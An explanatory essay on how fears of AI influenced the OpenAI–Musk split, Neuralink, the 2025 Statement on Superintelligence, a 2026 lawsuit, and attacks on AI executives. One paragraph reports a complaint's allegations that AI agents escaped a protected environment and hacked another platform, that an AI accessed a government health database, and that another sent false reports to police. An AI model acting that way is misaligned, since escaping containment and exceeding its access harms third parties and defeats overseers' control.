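By the summer of 2017, they had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money. Sutskever wanted to increase the lab's supply of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. They discussed forming a company, and Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of it. He said this would change quickly, and that he would eventually have a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

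On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman to admit a mistake. They feared that Musk would keep "unilateral absolute control" of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Musk had said he didn't want this, but they thought the negotiations had shown otherwise. They reminded him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he himself feared Hassabis might create one. They argued that it therefore made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

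Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He stopped the talks and told them either to leave or to carry on as a nonprofit. He left OpenAI early the next year, after proposing that it attach itself to his car company, Tesla.

This is the clearest case in the emails of fear changing a decision. Sutskever and Brockman had been about to make a final commitment, and admitted that they had let the prospect of money distract them from who would have control. Without the fear of dictatorship they might well have signed. But they also had other doubts that could have ended the deal, including whether they could trust Altman, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

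OpenAI still ended up with powerful owners after refusing Musk. It set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity. At the trial he argued that AI would end up "killing us all" if people who hoped to profit from it had it, then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, was for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer called the case "sour grapes" from a man who had lost a power struggle.

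On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims. Its role was advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)), so the verdict doesn't settle which side gave the truer account of why the founders fell out. The emails are more useful for that, although the people who released them were fighting a lawsuit and chose some of what to publish.

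### The house cat and the brain implant

Musk was also afraid of being outclassed. At a conference in 2016, he said that even in "the benign situation" people would be so far below an ultra-intelligent AI that "we'd be like a pet, or a house cat." He added that he didn't love the idea, according to Trusted Reviews' *Elon Musk's maddest predictions*. The AI doesn't harm people in this scenario, so he was objecting to low rank, to living under an owner, or to both.

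Musk's answer was "neural lace," which Business Insider described as a wireless link between brain and computer. That same year, he and several scientists and engineers founded Neuralink to develop brain implants. Like Kurzweil, Musk hoped that people could keep up with AI by merging with it. Isaacson gives a second reason, that an AI tied closely to a person would extend that person's will instead of developing its own goals.

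Those two reasons don't always go together. An implant might make someone much smarter and still leave them unable to control a separate superintelligence in a data center. It might also give whoever ran its software a very direct way to interfere with the person, which could worsen the concentration of power it was meant to prevent. Wait But Why discusses hackers who could change a person's thoughts or vote without the person noticing.

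Fear does seem to have affected what Musk chose to work on. When Wait But Why asked him why he had chosen brain implants over genetics, he said genetics was too slow, because a human takes twenty years to grow up and "We just don't have that amount of time." In 2017 he guessed that people without disabilities would be able to use the implants in eight to ten years. His interviewer rarely met researchers in the field who felt the same urgency.

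Researchers would have developed brain implants even without the fear, because implants can help people with paralysis and other disabilities. But there might have been one fewer well-funded company working on them. Any medical benefit from that company's work is a good result of the fear, whether or not merging with AI ever works.

By the 2026 trial, Musk was also describing superintelligence in terms that sound less like a contest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he compared it to a "very smart child" whose parents can't control it once it grows up but can teach it honesty and integrity. Yudkowsky would recognize the aim, though a machine, unlike a child, might not come prepared to learn from those who raise it.

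### A call for prohibition

Other frightened people have tried to stop the race. On October 22, 2025, Tegmark's institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be developed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in."

A short preamble defines the target as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It lists the concerns as economic obsolescence and disempowerment, "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control," national security risks, and possibly human extinction. The list covers all the fears this subject began with, and doesn't specify whether people would lose their freedom to the machine or to its owners. Someone who fears only one of these outcomes can sign without agreeing about the others,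 and signers don't have to believe that machines will be hostile.

The two conditions address different objections. Scientific consensus on safety would address the fear of a machine that kills people. Public buy-in matters to people who share Sparrow's concern about kind masters, since it would stop a company from building such a machine without asking the public. But people who agreed at the start might have no way to withdraw their agreement later, when Sparrow would say they'd need to.

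The word "controllably" makes the Statement's first condition stricter than it looks. Hinton signed the Statement, but he believes that people will never control a superintelligence and should instead build one that loves them. If he is right about control, the condition can't be met and the prohibition would never end, even if somebody built a superintelligence that loved people. Wozniak, who said that people want to be the family pet, also signed.

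Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that month, according to the Future of Life Institute. They included eight Nobel laureates, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed, as did Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. One of them explained in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter.

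The organizers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that people know this and know that others know it too. A senator who privately favors a ban may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone. Even if she learns that many colleagues agree, she may not act until she knows that they are also aware of this agreement, because only then can she count on their support. A public list of names can show her both that they agree and that they know others do.

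By December 2026, no country with a leading AI company had adopted the prohibition, and the companies were still building more capable systems. They would probably be doing much the same without the Statement. It may have made politicians more willing to discuss a ban, but a fair test would need to compare what they were willing to say before and after it, and rule out the effect of everything else that happened in AI that year.

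In November 2026, four nonprofits brought a case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two companies named SpaceX Super Intelligence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions) escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also lists other incidents, including an AI gaining access to an Australian government health database and another sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

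The nonprofits call these "loss of control" events, meaning that AI models acted without human intervention. This falls far short of the loss of control that the Statement's signatories fear. People can object to software that breaks into other people's computers without thinking about superintelligence, so the suit might have happened even if nobody had ever feared machine rule. But people who had worried about machine rule for years were probably quicker to see the incidents as a warning. The plaintiffs had to rely on California's general law against unfair competition because no law prohibited superintelligence.

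### Whether warnings distract or discredit

Critics of statements like this one often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. All then rated how much various risks concerned them.

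Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. The samples were big enough to make a large distraction effect unlikely. With 1,500 people in each of two groups, for example, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 0.07 standard deviations.

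The result addresses the critics' argument only for individual readers, who can worry about two things at once. Legislatures have limited days for hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page, so extinction could still take attention away from discrimination in both, even if no individual cares about discrimination any less. Testing that would require records of what legislators and editors spent time on before and after a burst of warnings.

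Worrying about a danger also doesn't commit anyone to a policy. In the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, reading about a more independent AI raised fear a little without detectably raising support for bans. A warning about machine takeover might raise support more, because it gives people a specific reason to want a ban, but it might also make the speaker sound like a crank. Researchers could test this by having the same expert recommend the same law to different groups, citing takeover to one, fraud to another and no danger to a third, then asking each group whether they supported the law and trusted the expert. If citing takeover raised support but lowered trust, campaigners would have to weigh one against the other.

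There is some evidence that people at least expected to lose credibility. Tegmark recalls that before 2015, many of the AI researchers he knew who had concerns hesitated to voice them for fear of seeming like alarmist technophobes. When his institute organized a conference on the subject in January 2015, it kept reporters out and chose the least alarming title it could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges." Leading researchers came, and more than 8,000 people eventually signed the resulting open letter.

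That conference is the strongest example of the fear leading to caution. Tegmark writes that before it, mostly a handful of independent thinkers had worked on these questions, with little effect on mainstream researchers. People worried about AI organized the conference and paid for research on making AI safe. Some of that research would have happened anyway, because a company can't easily sell a system that ignores instructions. But research on machines far more capable than any that existed then had no customers, and there would probably have been much less of it without worried people.

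### Threats and attacks

On April 10, 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he has pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police also looked for a woman who had called the suspect's hotel, in case she had helped him.

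When the suspect appeared in court in July, the judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health emerged (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)). No court had yet ruled on his motive. The manifesto is evidence of hatred for the people who run AI companies, but a person could hate them for endangering humanity, for threatening jobs, or for reasons only that person understands.

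The other incidents that Ellis and colleagues describe are also hard to classify. Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope bearing a senior executive's name. He told a guard that he needed to warn someone and that the executive was "going to be killed". The incident ended without violence or an arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children as "punishment" for a supposed theft, a stated grievance unrelated to AI taking over.

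A manifesto calling for the deaths of AI executives is uncomfortably close to how de Garis expected a war over AI to start. But a few threats and one firebombing are weak evidence that such a war is coming, especially since most Americans are concerned about AI and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

If the charges are true, hostility to AI probably explains why the attacker chose Altman. We can't know whether he would otherwise have attacked somebody else, or nobody. Violence does nothing to bring about the caution that peaceful critics want. A company can replace its chief executive within days, and Ellis and colleagues report that executives are already reconsidering their security and how they talk publicly about their products. If they speak less openly about the dangers, outsiders will find it harder to tell how well founded the fear is.
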